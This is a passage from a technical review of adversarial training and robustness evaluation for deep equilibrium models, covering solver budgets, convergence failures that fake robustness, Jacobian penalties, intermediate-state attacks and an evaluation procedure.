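The two training methods gave almost the same results. On CIFAR-10, the differences in clean accuracy and in accuracy under PGD were smaller than the reported margins of error. Each adversarially trained model did slightly worse under the attack it had not trained against. Under whichever attack lowered its accuracy more, the JIIO-trained model scored 37.31% on CIFAR-10 and the PGD-trained model scored 36.17%. The two tied on MNIST. With a range of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the figures were 51.25% and 50.14%. Judging by these two attacks, JIIO was at least as useful as PGD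 for training these models.

JIIO was also about three times as fast at finding an adversarial example for one MNIST image, taking 1,401 milliseconds with 80 iterations, compared with 4,360 for 20 PGD steps. One PGD step therefore took as long as about 12 JIIO iterations. The speed-up was smaller for whole training runs, which took 9 to 10 hours with JIIO and 20 to 21 with PGD on CIFAR-10, using the same three graphics cards. Memory use was nearly equal, at 2.19 gigabytes per batch with JIIO and 2.15 with PGD.

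How much computation JIIO saves depends on the PGD loop it replaces. In these experiments, the solver could run 18 forward and 20 backward iterations per PGD step, so 20 steps could take 360 applications of the cell and 400 products u · J. JIIO's 80 iterations take 80 of each. Yang, Pang and Liu used PGD-10 with at most 8 forward and 7 backward iterations per step, which takes at most 80 applications and 70 products. By this count, JIIO would save nothing over their loop, provided that the solver converges within so small a budget.

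Gurumurthy and colleagues report that the joint iteration often needs 50 to 100 iterations, compared with 10 to 20 for an ordinary DEQ. Shortening it is not an easy way to recover the advantage. They found 40 iterations enough to generate images but warn, without giving figures, that stopping early in adversarial training would significantly reduce robustness. A model trained on unfinished attacks learns to resist weaker adversarial images than those used to test it.

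The robustness evidence is also thin by current standards. Both test attacks rely on gradients, and the study includes neither AutoAttack nor any gradient-free attack, so gradient obfuscation could have inflated the robust accuracies. The study also doesn't adversarially train an explicit network for comparison. JIIO has no reported results at the usual l-infinity bound of 8/255, and the later DEQ studies by Yang and colleagues returned to ordinary PGD-10.

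### Starting from the previous solution

A simpler way to save work is to keep the ordinary loop but start each forward solve from the previous fixed point (a warm start). For the cell 0.9z + x with x = 1, the fixed point is 10. Raising x by 2/255 moves the fixed point to about 10.08. Plain iteration takes 66 steps to come within 0.01 of the new fixed point when started from zero, but only 20 when started from the old fixed point.

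*Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (Gao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) uses warm starts to speed up randomized smoothing on DEQs. Randomized smoothing classifies thousands of noisy copies of an image and uses the votes to guarantee, with high probability, that no small change to the image alters the prediction. The solver starts each batch of copies from the previous batch's solution. On CIFAR-10, 30 solver steps from zero certified 45% of images at an l2 distance of 0.5 and took 12.89 seconds per image. A single step from zero certified 13%, while a single step with warm starts certified 45% and took 1.79 seconds per image.

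Successive PGD images are also close together, so warm starts might transfer to adversarial training. Gao and colleagues trained some models against two-step PGD but describe warm starts only for certification. No published study appears to have used them to generate attacks while training a DEQ.

Gao and colleagues found that warm starts make successive predictions depend on each other, and they had to correct their guarantee by rerunning some copies from zero. In adversarial training, warm starts could also make the attack follow the gradient of a state that the model never reaches in use. After several attack steps, the state would have had many more than eight iterations, while the model classifies a new image after only eight from zero.

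If the cell has several fixed points, a warm start may lead the solver to a different one. In *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks*, Borisevich (2026) proves that an algorithm can follow a chosen fixed point as the input changes, given bounds on the inverse of I − J and on the cell's derivatives, among other conditions. The inverse doesn't exist where two fixed points merge, and following the solution past such a point requires a different method. Borisevich's theory doesn't cover adversarial attacks, and DEQs in general aren't guaranteed to satisfy these bounds.

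### Other ways to reduce the cost

The backward solve can also reuse work from the forward solve. *Efficient Training of Deep Equilibrium Models* (2023) estimates the gradient from the approximate inverse that Broyden's method builds during the forward solve. Yang, Pang and Liu tried a related technique, the adjoint Broyden method, as an attack on an adversarially trained DEQ with 10 million parameters. Accuracy at the equilibrium state was 52.34%, compared with 42.67% when PGD used the unrolled gradient. For a model with 48 million parameters, accuracy was 65.00% with the adjoint Broyden method and 48.58% with the unrolled gradient. They did not use the technique for training, but the higher accuracies show that it produced a much weaker attack, so it would be a poor substitute for the unrolled gradient.

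Other work speeds up the forward solve. *Consistency Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) trains a model to map any intermediate state directly to the equilibrium state, so inference takes only a few steps. The model learns from a DEQ's solver paths, which adversarial training would keep changing as it updates the weights. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* reports a speed-up of up to 4.75 times on CIFAR-10 from its restricted cell, with a small loss of accuracy, but this result is for ordinary image classification.

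Yang, Li and colleagues did test one shortcut in adversarial training at the 10-million-parameter size. They compute the loss at a randomly chosen intermediate state, so the forward solver can stop as soon as it reaches that state. Training speed rose from 30.2 to 39.9 images per second with PGD-AT and from 24.0 to 30.6 with TRADES. The speedup was a side effect of a change they introduced to make the model more robust.

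## Keeping the solver convergent under adversarial training

A solver budget of 8/7 is enough for normal training if a penalty keeps the cell's Jacobian J small. Yang, Pang and Liu used the same budget and penalty to train DEQ-Large adversarially with the exact gradient. The solver stopped converging and the attack stopped working too, so the model looked almost perfectly robust by the usual measure.

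### The failed model

Yang, Pang and Liu tested this model with two gradients and with the gradient-free Square attack. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | Gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.24 |
| PGD-10 | Exact | 79.97 |
| PGD-1000 | Exact | 80.10 |
| PGD-10 | Unrolled | 37.07 |
| PGD-1000 | Unrolled | 36.39 |
| Square | None | 5.95 |

PGD with the exact gradient raised accuracy by almost two percentage points, and using a hundred times as many steps did not help the attack. The Square attack reduced accuracy to 5.95%, so the model had almost no robustness.

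DEQs whose solvers converged scored between 36.70% and 42.67% under the same unrolled-gradient attack, so an evaluator who tested the failed model only with unrolled gradients would have mistaken it for an ordinary adversarially trained DEQ.

The problem is visible in the relative residuals, which were above 0.75 at every state on the path according to the paper's main text and above 1.0 according to its appendix. The relative residual is exactly 1 at the zero start, because the distance between f(0; x) and zero is the size of f(0; x). By this measure, eight iterations had brought the solver little or no closer to a fixed point. DEQ-XL, with about 48 million parameters, failed in the same way, with residuals above 1.0.

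Clean accuracy did not reveal the convergence failure. The failed model classified 78.24% of clean images correctly, compared with 78.03% for a model trained with unrolled gradients, whose solver did converge. Training rewards a correct prediction from whatever state the solver returns, even if that state is not a fixed point. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a similar case in which a trained transformer that applies one block repeatedly performs its task after a set number of iterations without reaching a fixed point.

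PGD-AT has no safeguard against this outcome, because the loss on attacked images falls whether the model becomes robust or the attack stops working. The choice of checkpoint probably made matters worse. Yang, Pang and Liu kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on held-out images under ready-made PGD-10, which used the same gradient as training. With the exact gradient, that rule favours checkpoints at which the attack fails. Earlier checkpoints may have been sounder, but the study leaves evaluating them to future work.

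### How an unconverged state misleads an attack

If the solver diverges, the implicit function theorem can give the correct derivative of the fixed point but the wrong direction for an attack. For example, the cell f(z; x) = 1.1z + x has a fixed point at −10x, so the theorem gives a derivative of −10. Plain iteration from zero moves away from that point, producing x, 2.1x, 3.31x and so on. After eight steps the output is 11.44x, and its derivative is 11.44.

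Suppose the classifier uses the eighth state and the loss rises with it. The attacker should then raise x, but the exact gradient is negative, so PGD lowers x. With x = 1 and an allowed change of 0.1, PGD moves x to 0.9 and keeps it there. The output falls from 11.44 to 10.29, and the loss falls with it. If this happens during training, the model learns from inputs that are easier than the originals.

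With five damped steps and λ = 0.5, the unrolled gradient for this cell is 2.76, which is too small but has the right sign for the output the classifier uses. Square would also find the right direction, because it compares the outputs for different inputs.

This example is only an illustration. It requires the forward solver to fail while the backward solver succeeds. If plain iteration were also used for the backward problem and stopped after seven steps, the derivative would be 9.49, which has the right sign. Broyden's method, which Yang, Pang and Liu used in both directions, would find the forward solution −10x in two steps. Their cell is also nonlinear, with thousands of numbers in its state, and its residuals were much larger than the 0.16 reached here after eight steps. The accuracies in the table are consistent with sign errors of this kind but do not prove them.

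### Larger solver budgets

The most direct remedy is to let the solver run longer. Yang, Pang and Liu trained DEQ-Large with three larger solver budgets. In the table, accuracies are in per cent, speed is in training images per second, and a dash marks a figure missing from the study.

| Training gradient | Budget | Clean | PGD-10, exact | PGD-10, unrolled | Square | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
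| Exact | 8/7 | 78.24 | 79.97 | 37.07 | 5.95 | 28.3 |
| Exact | 18/20 | 73.16 | 39.92 | 40.00 | 47.20 | 22.3 |
| Exact | 30/30 | 81.17 | 41.51 | 37.12 | – | 7.6 |
| Exact | 50/50 | 73.51 | 37.29 | 36.70 | – | 5.3 |
| Unrolled | 8/7 | 78.03 | 48.03 | 42.67 | 45.34 | 35.4 |

At 18/20 the solver converged and the false robustness disappeared. The two gradients gave nearly identical results, and the Square attack became weaker than PGD, as expected when PGD's gradients are informative.

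This budget slowed training by only 21%, although it more than doubled both iteration limits. The solver may often have stopped before reaching them. Larger budgets took much longer, with one pass through the 50,000 training images taking about 37 minutes at 18/20 and 1.8 hours at 30/30. They did not improve robustness. Under whichever gradient gave the stronger attack, accuracy was 39.92% at 18/20, 37.12% at 30/30 and 36.70% at 50/50. Clean accuracy varied without a trend, and the study reports no error bars, so differences of a few points may be noise.

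A higher limit also does not stop fixed points from becoming harder to find during training. By the end of normal training, a DEQ can need more than three times as many iterations as at the start, which Bai and colleagues interpret as the model tending to learn "deeper" networks.

Too few solver iterations can also ruin normal training. Bai and colleagues trained a language model without a Jacobian penalty and reached a perplexity of 24.0 with 30 iterations and 26.0 with 20. With 15, training diverged, which they attribute to very noisy gradients. The divergence was obvious, but under adversarial training the same kind of failure can look like a success, because a useless gradient weakens the attack used to measure progress.

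### Unrolled gradients at the small budget

With unrolled gradients, Yang, Pang and Liu could keep the budget at 8/7. The relative residual fell along the path to 0.04 at the last state. Training ran 59% faster than with the exact gradient at 18/20. Robust accuracy under the stronger of the two gradients was 42.67%, nearly three points higher than that of the best model trained with the exact gradient.

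Unrolling may have helped for two reasons. It tends to limit the Jacobian's spectral radius, as Geng and colleagues found in normal training. It also gives the attack the true gradient of the last few steps, even when the solver has not converged, so training continues to use images that are hard for the model. The results can't separate these effects because the attack and the weight update always used the same type of gradient. Training with unrolled gradients for the attack and exact ones for the weights, or the reverse, would separate them.

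A residual of 0.04 indicates only loose convergence. Bai and colleagues set their forward solver's tolerance at 0.001, and *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* accepts a fixed point as verified only below 0.000000001. How far a given residual leaves the solver from the fixed point depends on the cell. For the cell f(z; x) = az + x, the gap between f(z; x) and z is (1 − a) times the distance from z to the fixed point. With a = 0.95 and x = 1, the fixed point is 20, but the relative residual is already 0.04 at z = 10.9, so a solver can report a small error when it is little more than halfway to the fixed point.

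Even when the solver converges, training with an approximate gradient can give poor results. *Gradient descent dynamics for deep equilibrium models* (2025) proves that adding terms to the Neumann version of the unrolled gradient can make training settle on suboptimal weights, even in a scalar linear model with an exact forward solution.

### Jacobian regularization

Training can make the fixed point easier to find by keeping the spectral radius of J small, instead of giving the solver more time. The power method estimates the spectral radius by repeatedly multiplying a vector by J and measuring how fast it grows. Bai and colleagues considered this too computationally demanding for a training penalty, so they used the Frobenius norm of J, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries and is never smaller than the spectral radius.

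Computing the Frobenius norm directly would require every entry of J, but a random vector ε gives an estimate if its entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Backpropagating ε once through the cell gives the product ε · J, whose jth entry is the sum of εᵢJᵢⱼ over i. When this sum is squared and averaged over many draws of ε, the products of different terms cancel out and only the squares Jᵢⱼ² remain. The average squared length of ε · J is therefore the squared Frobenius norm.

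For example, let J have the rows (2, −2) and (−2, 2). Its largest eigenvalue, and so its spectral radius, is 4. Multiplying J by the fixed vector (1, 1) gives (0, 0), which would suggest that J is harmless. Multiplying J by a random vector (ε₁, ε₂) gives a vector with squared length 8(ε₁ − ε₂)², which averages 16. This equals the sum of J's four squared entries, so the Frobenius norm is 4.

The training loss becomes

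L + γ‖ε · J‖²/d,

where d is the number of entries in the state and γ is the weight of the penalty. One random vector per update is enough, because averaging over the batch reduces the noise. The extra product takes about as much computation as one backward iteration. Memory use rises by roughly 30%, because training has to differentiate through the product. On CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues applied the penalty to a random 5% of updates, with γ = 0.5.

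The penalty works well in normal training. Without it, a DEQ needed 17 iterations to reach 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and fell to 89.1% when stopped after six. With the penalty, six iterations were enough for 93.1%. The penalty's weight, γ, needs some tuning. At a limit of six iterations, accuracy was 92.9% with γ = 0.1, 93.1% with 0.6 and 92.7% with 1.2. Bai and colleagues say that the penalty alleviates the growing instability without fundamentally solving it. The Jacobian's norm still grows during training, but more slowly.

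### Why a heavier penalty did not rescue the exact gradient

The failed DEQ-Large had been trained with γ = 0.4. Yang, Pang and Liu repeated the training at 8/7 with γ set to 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 and 3.2. All relative residuals stayed above 0.6, and the Square attack remained far more effective than ready-made PGD.

They also tracked the spectral radius on held-out images while training two models. The model with the exact gradient and an explicit penalty weight of γ = 3.2 became unstable. Its spectral radius rose far above 1 from the 65th checkpoint onwards, although its accuracy under ready-made PGD-10 was above 60%. With unrolled gradients and one eighth of that penalty weight (γ = 0.4), the spectral radius stayed below or around 1 throughout training.

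The study does not explain why the penalty failed, but the penalty's form suggests one possible reason. It measures an average over all directions of the state, while convergence depends on the worst direction. For example, if the state has 100,000 numbers and J multiplies every direction by 0.5, the expected penalty before weighting is 0.25. If J multiplies just one of those directions by 2 instead, the penalty rises only to 0.25004, but the spectral radius rises from 0.5 to 2 and plain iteration diverges.

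The penalty also applies only at the state the solver returns. If that state is not a fixed point, a small Jacobian there is little evidence about the rest of the path. Finally, the penalty is traded off against a classification loss whose gradients are unreliable once the solver has failed, and increasing the penalty's weight does not correct those gradients.

### A heavier penalty with unrolled gradients

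The penalty weight γ can still matter when the gradient is usable. Yang, Li and colleagues trained DEQ-Large with unrolled gradients and found that γ = 0.4 made PGD-AT unstable and gave poorer robustness. Raising γ to 2.0 improved performance during training. With TRADES, the choice between the two weights made only a marginal difference.

The earlier study obtained a convergent model with γ = 0.4, using PGD-AT and unrolled gradients, so this weight may be close to the minimum that works. The comparison of the two weights includes robustness during training but no residuals or spectral radii, so it shows that the heavier penalty helped, but not that it did so by improving convergence.

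Yang, Li and colleagues suspect that TRADES itself regularizes the model. This is plausible because, in the cell az + x with a between 0 and 1, lowering a makes the solver converge faster and also makes the fixed point less sensitive to changes in the input. Lower sensitivity reduces the TRADES penalty, which PGD-AT lacks.

Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every update, is not a substitute for the Jacobian penalty. It is standard in the adversarial training of explicit networks, but when Yang, Li and colleagues tried a common setting, 0.0005, with PGD-AT, the loss became undefined after about 20 epochs. Bai and colleagues had already found that weight decay often made convergence worse in normal training. They point out that it acts only on individual weights, while stability also depends on the nonlinear parts of the cell.

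### Guaranteeing convergence through the design of the cell

Restricting the cell can rule out instability, which a penalty only discourages. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* bounds the cell's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one application can stretch the distance between any two states. A constant below 1 guarantees a unique fixed point and convergence in both the forward and backward passes. The bound applies at every state, while the Jacobian penalty applies only at the state the solver returns.

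To obtain the bound, the design limits each component of the cell. It scales down the activation function, replaces plain skip connections with weighted averages, and rescales the convolution weights after any update that pushes them above a set norm. The most important change is to group normalisation, which now only subtracts the mean. Ordinary group normalisation also divides by the standard deviation of a group of values, with a small constant such as 0.00001 to avoid division by zero. When the values are almost equal, this division can magnify differences by a factor of more than 300. With ordinary group normalisation restored and everything else unchanged, the solver again used all 18 of its forward iterations.

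The restriction lowers accuracy. In normal training on CIFAR-10, an unrestricted DEQ reached 93.23% with an average of 17.9 forward iterations. A bound of 1.0, just outside the guaranteed range, gave 91.44% with 5.4 iterations, and a bound of 0.03 gave 90.47% with 2. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), which applies a similar idea to transformers, also warns that too strong a contraction severely limits what a model can express.

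Weight updates could not break convergence in such a model, whatever images it trained on, so the failure at 8/7 should not recur. However, the study includes no adversarial training, where the loss of capacity might matter more. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD-AT needs larger networks than normal training does.

### A checklist for convergence

The following checks would have exposed the failed model. They concern only the equilibrium state, so a model that passes them can still appear more robust than it is if the attack ignores its intermediate states.

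1. **Relative residuals on clean and attacked images.** Measure both with the iteration limit that the model uses for classification, because an attack could disrupt the solver only on the images it changes. Values near 1 mean that the solver has made almost no progress from zero. Then run extra iterations to see whether the residual continues to fall. For 1.1z + x it levels off at 0.09 while the state grows without limit. A very low residual can mislead too: *The Equilibrium Is the Initialization* (2026) documents a model whose solver succeeded trivially because the fixed point was its starting state. Comparing the returned state with the start reveals this.

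2. **The spectral radius throughout training.** A late checkpoint can be unstable even if earlier ones were not. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that plain iteration practically never reaches a fixed point when the spectral radius is above 1, and converges more slowly than exponentially when it is exactly 1. Broyden's method can sometimes find a fixed point anyway, so a value above 1 is a reason to examine the residuals and not proof of failure.

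3. **Accuracy under attack compared with clean accuracy.** An attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so a competent attack should not raise accuracy. If it does, as in the failed model, its gradients are probably wrong. More attack steps should not raise accuracy either.

4. **PGD with both gradients.** In the failed model, accuracy under the exact gradient was 43 points higher than under the unrolled one. At 18/20 the two differed by less than 0.1 points. Agreement is reassuring but not sufficient, since both gradients start from the same returned state.

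5. **Square compared with PGD.** Square should normally be the weaker attack. It was weaker by about seven points for the model trained at 18/20 and by about three for the model trained with unrolled gradients. In the failed model it was stronger than PGD with either gradient, which makes it the one attack here that revealed how little robustness the model had.

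## Measuring the robustness of the trained model

A DEQ can appear more robust than it is even when its solver converges. Yang, Pang and Liu trained a DEQ-Large with unrolled gradients at 8/7, then classified images from an early state on the solver's path instead of the equilibrium state. This early-state readout had 51.90% accuracy under PGD with the unrolled gradient at the last state. With the same weights and readout, accuracy fell to 29.38% under PGD and 25.41% under AutoAttack when the attacks used a gradient from an intermediate state.

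A robust accuracy therefore means little unless we know which state the model classifies from and which gradients the attacker has. Even then, it is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed where the ones tried failed. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) note in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, that computing the exact value is intractable in general. The best available estimate is the lowest accuracy over all attacks tried, since it is the tightest upper bound.

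The leaderboard excludes classifiers that run an optimization loop to make a prediction, because backpropagating through the loop is difficult and no standard attack is reliable against them. A DEQ's solver creates much the same difficulty, although it looks for a fixed point rather than an optimum. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, recommends designing attacks for the particular defence in such cases.

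### Three ways to read out a prediction

Every state on a DEQ's path has the same shape, so the final classification layer can use any of them. Yang, Pang and Liu compared three readouts:

- The equilibrium readout uses the last state, as a DEQ normally does.
- The early-state readout stops the solver after a fixed number of iterations. For the DEQ-Large above, it uses the third state.
- The average readout takes the mean of all the states.

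The choice doesn't affect memory use, which was 3.77 gigabytes for each, because the average needs only a running sum.

The argument for an early readout is that a perturbed input adds distortion at every iteration, so an early state should contain less of it. Results with ready-made attacks seemed to confirm this. With a training budget of 18/20, models trained with the exact gradient had 40.00% accuracy at the equilibrium state and 51.07% at the best intermediate state under PGD with the unrolled gradient. With a budget of 50/50, they had 36.70% and 73.93%.

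Yang, Pang and Liu attribute the difference to gradient obfuscation, because the gradient at the last state can point the wrong way for an earlier one. In the earlier example, a colour value feeds equally into a slow direction (a = 0.95) and a fast one (a = 0), and the loss rises by 1 per unit along the slow direction and falls by 5 per unit along the fast one. With plain iteration from zero, the derivatives of the eighth state along these directions are 6.73 and 1, so raising the colour value increases the loss by 6.73 − 5 = 1.73 per unit. The derivatives of the third state are 2.85 and 1, so the same change lowers the loss there by 2.15 per unit. An attack that follows even the exact gradient at the eighth state would therefore make the image easier to classify from the third.

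Neural ODEs, which compute their output by solving a differential equation numerically, have a similar problem. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020) found that solvers with adaptive step sizes made PGD fail, while a gradient-free attack still succeeded.

### Estimating gradients at intermediate states

One method, the simultaneous adjoint, updates u, the vector used in the exact gradient, alongside the forward solver. Broyden's method already maintains a matrix B that approximates the inverse of J − I. At iteration n, the attacker measures the error in the backward equation at the current state, v = uₙ · J + ∂L/∂zₙ − uₙ, and uses B to correct the adjoint, giving uₙ₊₁ = uₙ − βv · B. Multiplying the adjoint by ∂f/∂x gives a gradient for that point on the path. The step size β was 0.5 for the model trained with unrolled gradients and 0.05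 for the 50/50 model. Unlike in JIIO, the image stays fixed while the solver runs. The adjoint follows the path closely. In the model trained with unrolled gradients, the most damaging attack on a readout at zₙ always came from uₙ₊₁, which depends directly on zₙ.

The other method computes the unrolled gradient from an intermediate state zᵢ instead of the last one. The loss is computed from the state after the k damped steps, so the gradient may not suit a readout at zᵢ itself. The strongest attack on the third-state readout of DEQ-Large started from the first state and took one undamped step (k = 1, λ = 1), while unrolling from the third state gave a weak attack. Yang, Pang and Liu infer that the perturbation has to pass through further iterations before it does enough damage.

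An attacker can also average the gradients from all the states. All of these gradients are estimates, and backpropagating through the solver itself would be a more direct test. Yang, Pang and Liu point out that an attacker need not keep memory use constant, and eight iterations are few enough to store. Neither their study nor its 2023 follow-up reports such an attack. The Reversible DEQ of McCallum and colleagues would provide the gradient through the solver by design.

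### Results for DEQ-Large

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the DEQ-Large trained with unrolled gradients at 8/7. In each pair, the first figure is the accuracy under PGD-10 and the second is under AutoAttack.

| Attacker's gradient | Equilibrium readout | Early-state readout | Average readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.03 | 79.57 | 79.67 |
| Unrolled, last state | 42.67 / 37.27 | 51.90 / 56.86 | 49.02 / 50.45 |
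| Unrolled, intermediate state | 62.24 / 65.53 | 29.38 / 25.41 | 55.10 / 58.63 |
| Unrolled, average of gradients | 51.52 / 49.66 | 34.20 / 49.74 | 47.12 / 48.37 |
| Adjoint, last state | 49.81 / 51.48 | 54.90 / 61.12 | 51.52 / 56.06 |
| Adjoint, intermediate state | 59.49 / 61.95 | 39.19 / 55.47 | 52.43 / 58.69 |
| Adjoint, average of gradients | 54.91 / 52.95 | 42.76 / 56.84 | 49.47 / 55.02 |
| Lowest | 37.27 | 25.41 | 47.12 |

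The early-state readout was the most accurate when the attacker used the last state, but the least accurate overall. The average readout was never the most accurate under last-state or intermediate-state PGD, but no attack reduced its accuracy below 47.12%. An attack aimed at one state damages the others less, and averaging lets the less damaged states compensate.

The model trained with the exact gradient at 50/50 shows the same pattern more strongly. Its figures are for PGD-10 only.

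| Attacker's gradient | Equilibrium readout | Early-state readout | Average readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 73.51 | 86.98 | 75.12 |
| Unrolled, last state | 36.70 | 73.93 | 39.18 |
| Unrolled, intermediate state | 69.29 | 18.24 | 68.83 |
| Unrolled, average of gradients | 48.08 | 26.22 | 49.10 |
| Adjoint, last state | 37.77 | 75.25 | 40.20 |
| Adjoint, intermediate state | 70.52 | 12.44 | 72.41 |
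| Adjoint, average of gradients | 43.70 | 40.12 | 45.06 |
| Lowest | 36.70 | 12.44 | 39.18 |

Here the early-state readout had 13 points more clean accuracy than the equilibrium readout and twice its accuracy under last-state PGD, but an intermediate-state attack reduced the early-state readout's accuracy to 12.44%. Yang, Pang and Liu score each model by its best readout under that readout's strongest attack, which gives 47.12% for the model trained with unrolled gradients and 39.18% for the 50/50 model. For DEQ-XL, averaging also gave the highest worst-case accuracy, 51.70%, compared with 43.97% for the equilibrium readout and 48.88% for the early-state readout.

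These scores may overstate the average readout's robustness. Yang, Pang and Liu chose the intermediate-state attack because of the damage it did to the early-state readout, so a different starting state might do more damage to the average readout. The averaged gradient also doesn't exactly match the average readout, because it averages the gradients of a separate loss for each state, while the readout computes a single loss from the averaged state.

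How the minimum is taken also matters. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the images, its accuracy is 50% under either attack but 0% against an attacker who can choose between them for each image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore recommends finding the worst attack for each image. Yang, Pang and Liu instead report the lowest accuracy under any one attack, counting AutoAttack as one. The difference can be noticeable even among standard attacks. For one explicit network that Croce and Hein tested, the strongest component of AutoAttack left 29.10% accuracy and all four together left 26.93%.

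To check their attacks, Yang, Pang and Liu ran them on a DEQ-Large without adversarial training. At the equilibrium readout, every unrolled attack reduced accuracy to 0%, while the adjoint attacks left between 3.69% and 11.45%. They conclude that all the attacks are reliably strong. But ready-made PGD also reduces this model's accuracy to 0%, so breaking the model doesn't show that an attack is strong enough to test an adversarially trained DEQ.

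### When AutoAttack is weaker than PGD

In 14 of the 18 pairs in the first table, AutoAttack left higher accuracy than PGD-10, once by 16 points. This is a warning sign because AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks run for 100 iterations, ten times as many as PGD-10. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models, it gave lower accuracy than the original evaluation for all but one, where it gave accuracy 0.03 points higher.

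Some of the discrepancy could come from Auto-PGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) found that Auto-PGD often does no better than PGD with a fixed step, and sometimes does worse. That might explain small differences, but it is unlikely to explain a 16-point gap, because AutoAttack combines four attacks.

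Yang, Pang and Liu suggest that AutoAttack overfits to the gradients it receives. The images it finds cause errors when the model classifies from the state those gradients come from, but fewer errors when it classifies from another state. They also point out that the gradients are only approximate. By either explanation, the high scores are due to misdirected attacks rather than a robust model.

The results for Square support the first explanation. Run separately against this DEQ-Large, Square left 45.34% accuracy. AutoAttack includes Square, which doesn't use gradients, so an AutoAttack run aimed at the equilibrium readout should have done about as well even if the gradients were useless. Yet five of AutoAttack's six scores for that readout are between 49.66% and 65.53%. This is probably because AutoAttack looked for images that fool the model at one state, while the evaluation classified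 them from another, and such images may transfer badly. Croce and Hein note that FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, returns images on or very close to the decision boundary, where a small change in the classifier can undo the attack.

### Searching 144 attacks

Yang, Li and colleagues replaced the single intermediate-state attack with a systematic search. They unrolled from each of the eight states, for one to nine steps, with damping factors of 0.5 and 1. This gives 8 × 9 × 2 = 144 versions of PGD-10, and they report the model's lowest accuracy under any of them.

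The search lowered accuracy for every model Yang, Li and colleagues tested, by 0.91 to 5.69 points compared with ready-made PGD. Accuracy fell from 50.55% to 49.45% for their standard PGD-AT model and from 51.92% to 50.46% for their standard TRADES model. With the strongest setting from the search, AutoAttack was stronger than PGD against all four TRADES models, by 0.13 to 3.68 points, and also against the four PGD-AT models. The researchers credit the search with avoiding very inaccurate gradients.

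A change of readout may also have helped. The main text describes choosing the early state by its accuracy under ready-made PGD-10, but according to the appendix, the experiments always used the second-to-last state. That state is probably much closer to the equilibrium state than the third state was. This would explain why intermediate-state attacks lowered the standard PGD-AT model's score by only 1.1 points, but lowered the score of the 2022 model's early-state readout by more than 22. The two early-state scores are therefore not directly comparable.

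The anomaly did not disappear entirely. Yang, Li and colleagues tested Auto-PGD on the strongest model with seven of the best settings. It was stronger than PGD in the four settings with five unrolled steps, leaving 53.29% to 53.92% accuracy. It was weaker in the other three, which used four, six or seven steps, leaving about 57% compared with about 55% for PGD. The models were trained with five unrolled steps, so attacks using a different number may again have targeted a slightly different output. More reassuringly, Square left about 67% accuracy on 1,000 test images, well above what the gradient-based attacks left.

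The count of 144 also overstates the variety of the attacks, because they all use the same estimator. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that many nearly identical attacks add little. For the strongest model, the best attack with λ = 1 left 59.14% accuracy, while with λ = 0.5 the best attack from each starting state left between 55.18% and 55.68%. Undamped steps had worked best in 2022, so the right setting depends on the model and the readout. The search omits the adjoint because it was weaker than unrolling for these models, but the adjoint gave the strongest attack on the early-state readout of the 50/50 model.

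### An evaluation procedure

The following procedure combines the strengths of the two studies and avoids choosing the readout on test data.

1. Fix the perturbation range and the solver budget. Assume that the attacker knows the weights, the solver and the readout.

2. Set aside some training images as a development set. Use them to choose the checkpoint and the readout, and confirm on them that the solver converges.

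3. Attack the development images with the exact and unrolled gradients at the last state, with the full grid of intermediate-state attacks, and with the adjoint and averaged gradients. PGD-10 with the unrolled gradient took Yang, Pang and Liu 5.4 seconds per batch. If a batch held 96 images, as in training, 144 such attacks would take a little over two hours for 1,000 images and more than 22 hours for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10.

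4. Classify every attacked image with every candidate readout, and count an image as correct only if it withstands all the attacks. Choose the readout with the highest score that also meets a minimum clean accuracy set in advance. Both studies describe choosing the early state by ready-made PGD, a rule that would favour the 50/50 model's early state, with its apparent 73.93%, over its equilibrium state.

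5. Run AutoAttack with the strongest gradients from step 3, judging success by the chosen readout. Let Square query that readout directly. If AutoAttack leaves higher accuracy than PGD, improve the attack before going on. Do the same if Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks, the threshold at which Croce and colleagues flag a result as unreliable.

6. Double the number of attack steps until accuracy stops falling. Then widen the perturbation range and check that accuracy drops to the level of random guessing or below. If it doesn't, the attack is failing for some reason other than the model's robustness.

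7. Run the attacks on the test images with the readout fixed. Report clean accuracy, accuracy under each attack, and the share of images that withstand all of them. Strengthening the attack after seeing test results is legitimate, because adding attacks can only lower that share. Changing the readout at this stage is not, because it can raise the score by chance.

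## Training on randomly chosen intermediate states

Ordinary adversarial training computes its loss from the equilibrium state alone. If the solver runs for eight iterations, the first seven states affect the loss only through the last one, and nothing requires them to give correct predictions. Yang, Li and colleagues argue that this leaves the solver's path under-regulated, since attacks through intermediate states still succeed after adversarial training. They propose computing the adversarial loss at a randomly chosen state instead. This made training faster, but its effect on robustness was small and inconsistent.

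### How the gap between two paths grows

Let zₜ be the states for a clean image x and z̃ₜ the states for the attacked image x + δ. Both paths start at zero. With plain iteration, the difference after the next step is

z̃ₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁ = f(z̃ₜ; x + δ) − f(zₜ; x).

Subtracting and adding f(z̃ₜ; x), the cell's output for the attacked state and the clean image, splits this difference into two parts. By the triangle inequality,

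‖z̃ₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖ ≤ ‖f(z̃ₜ; x + δ) − f(z̃ₜ; x)‖ + ‖f(z̃ₜ; x) − f(zₜ; x)‖.

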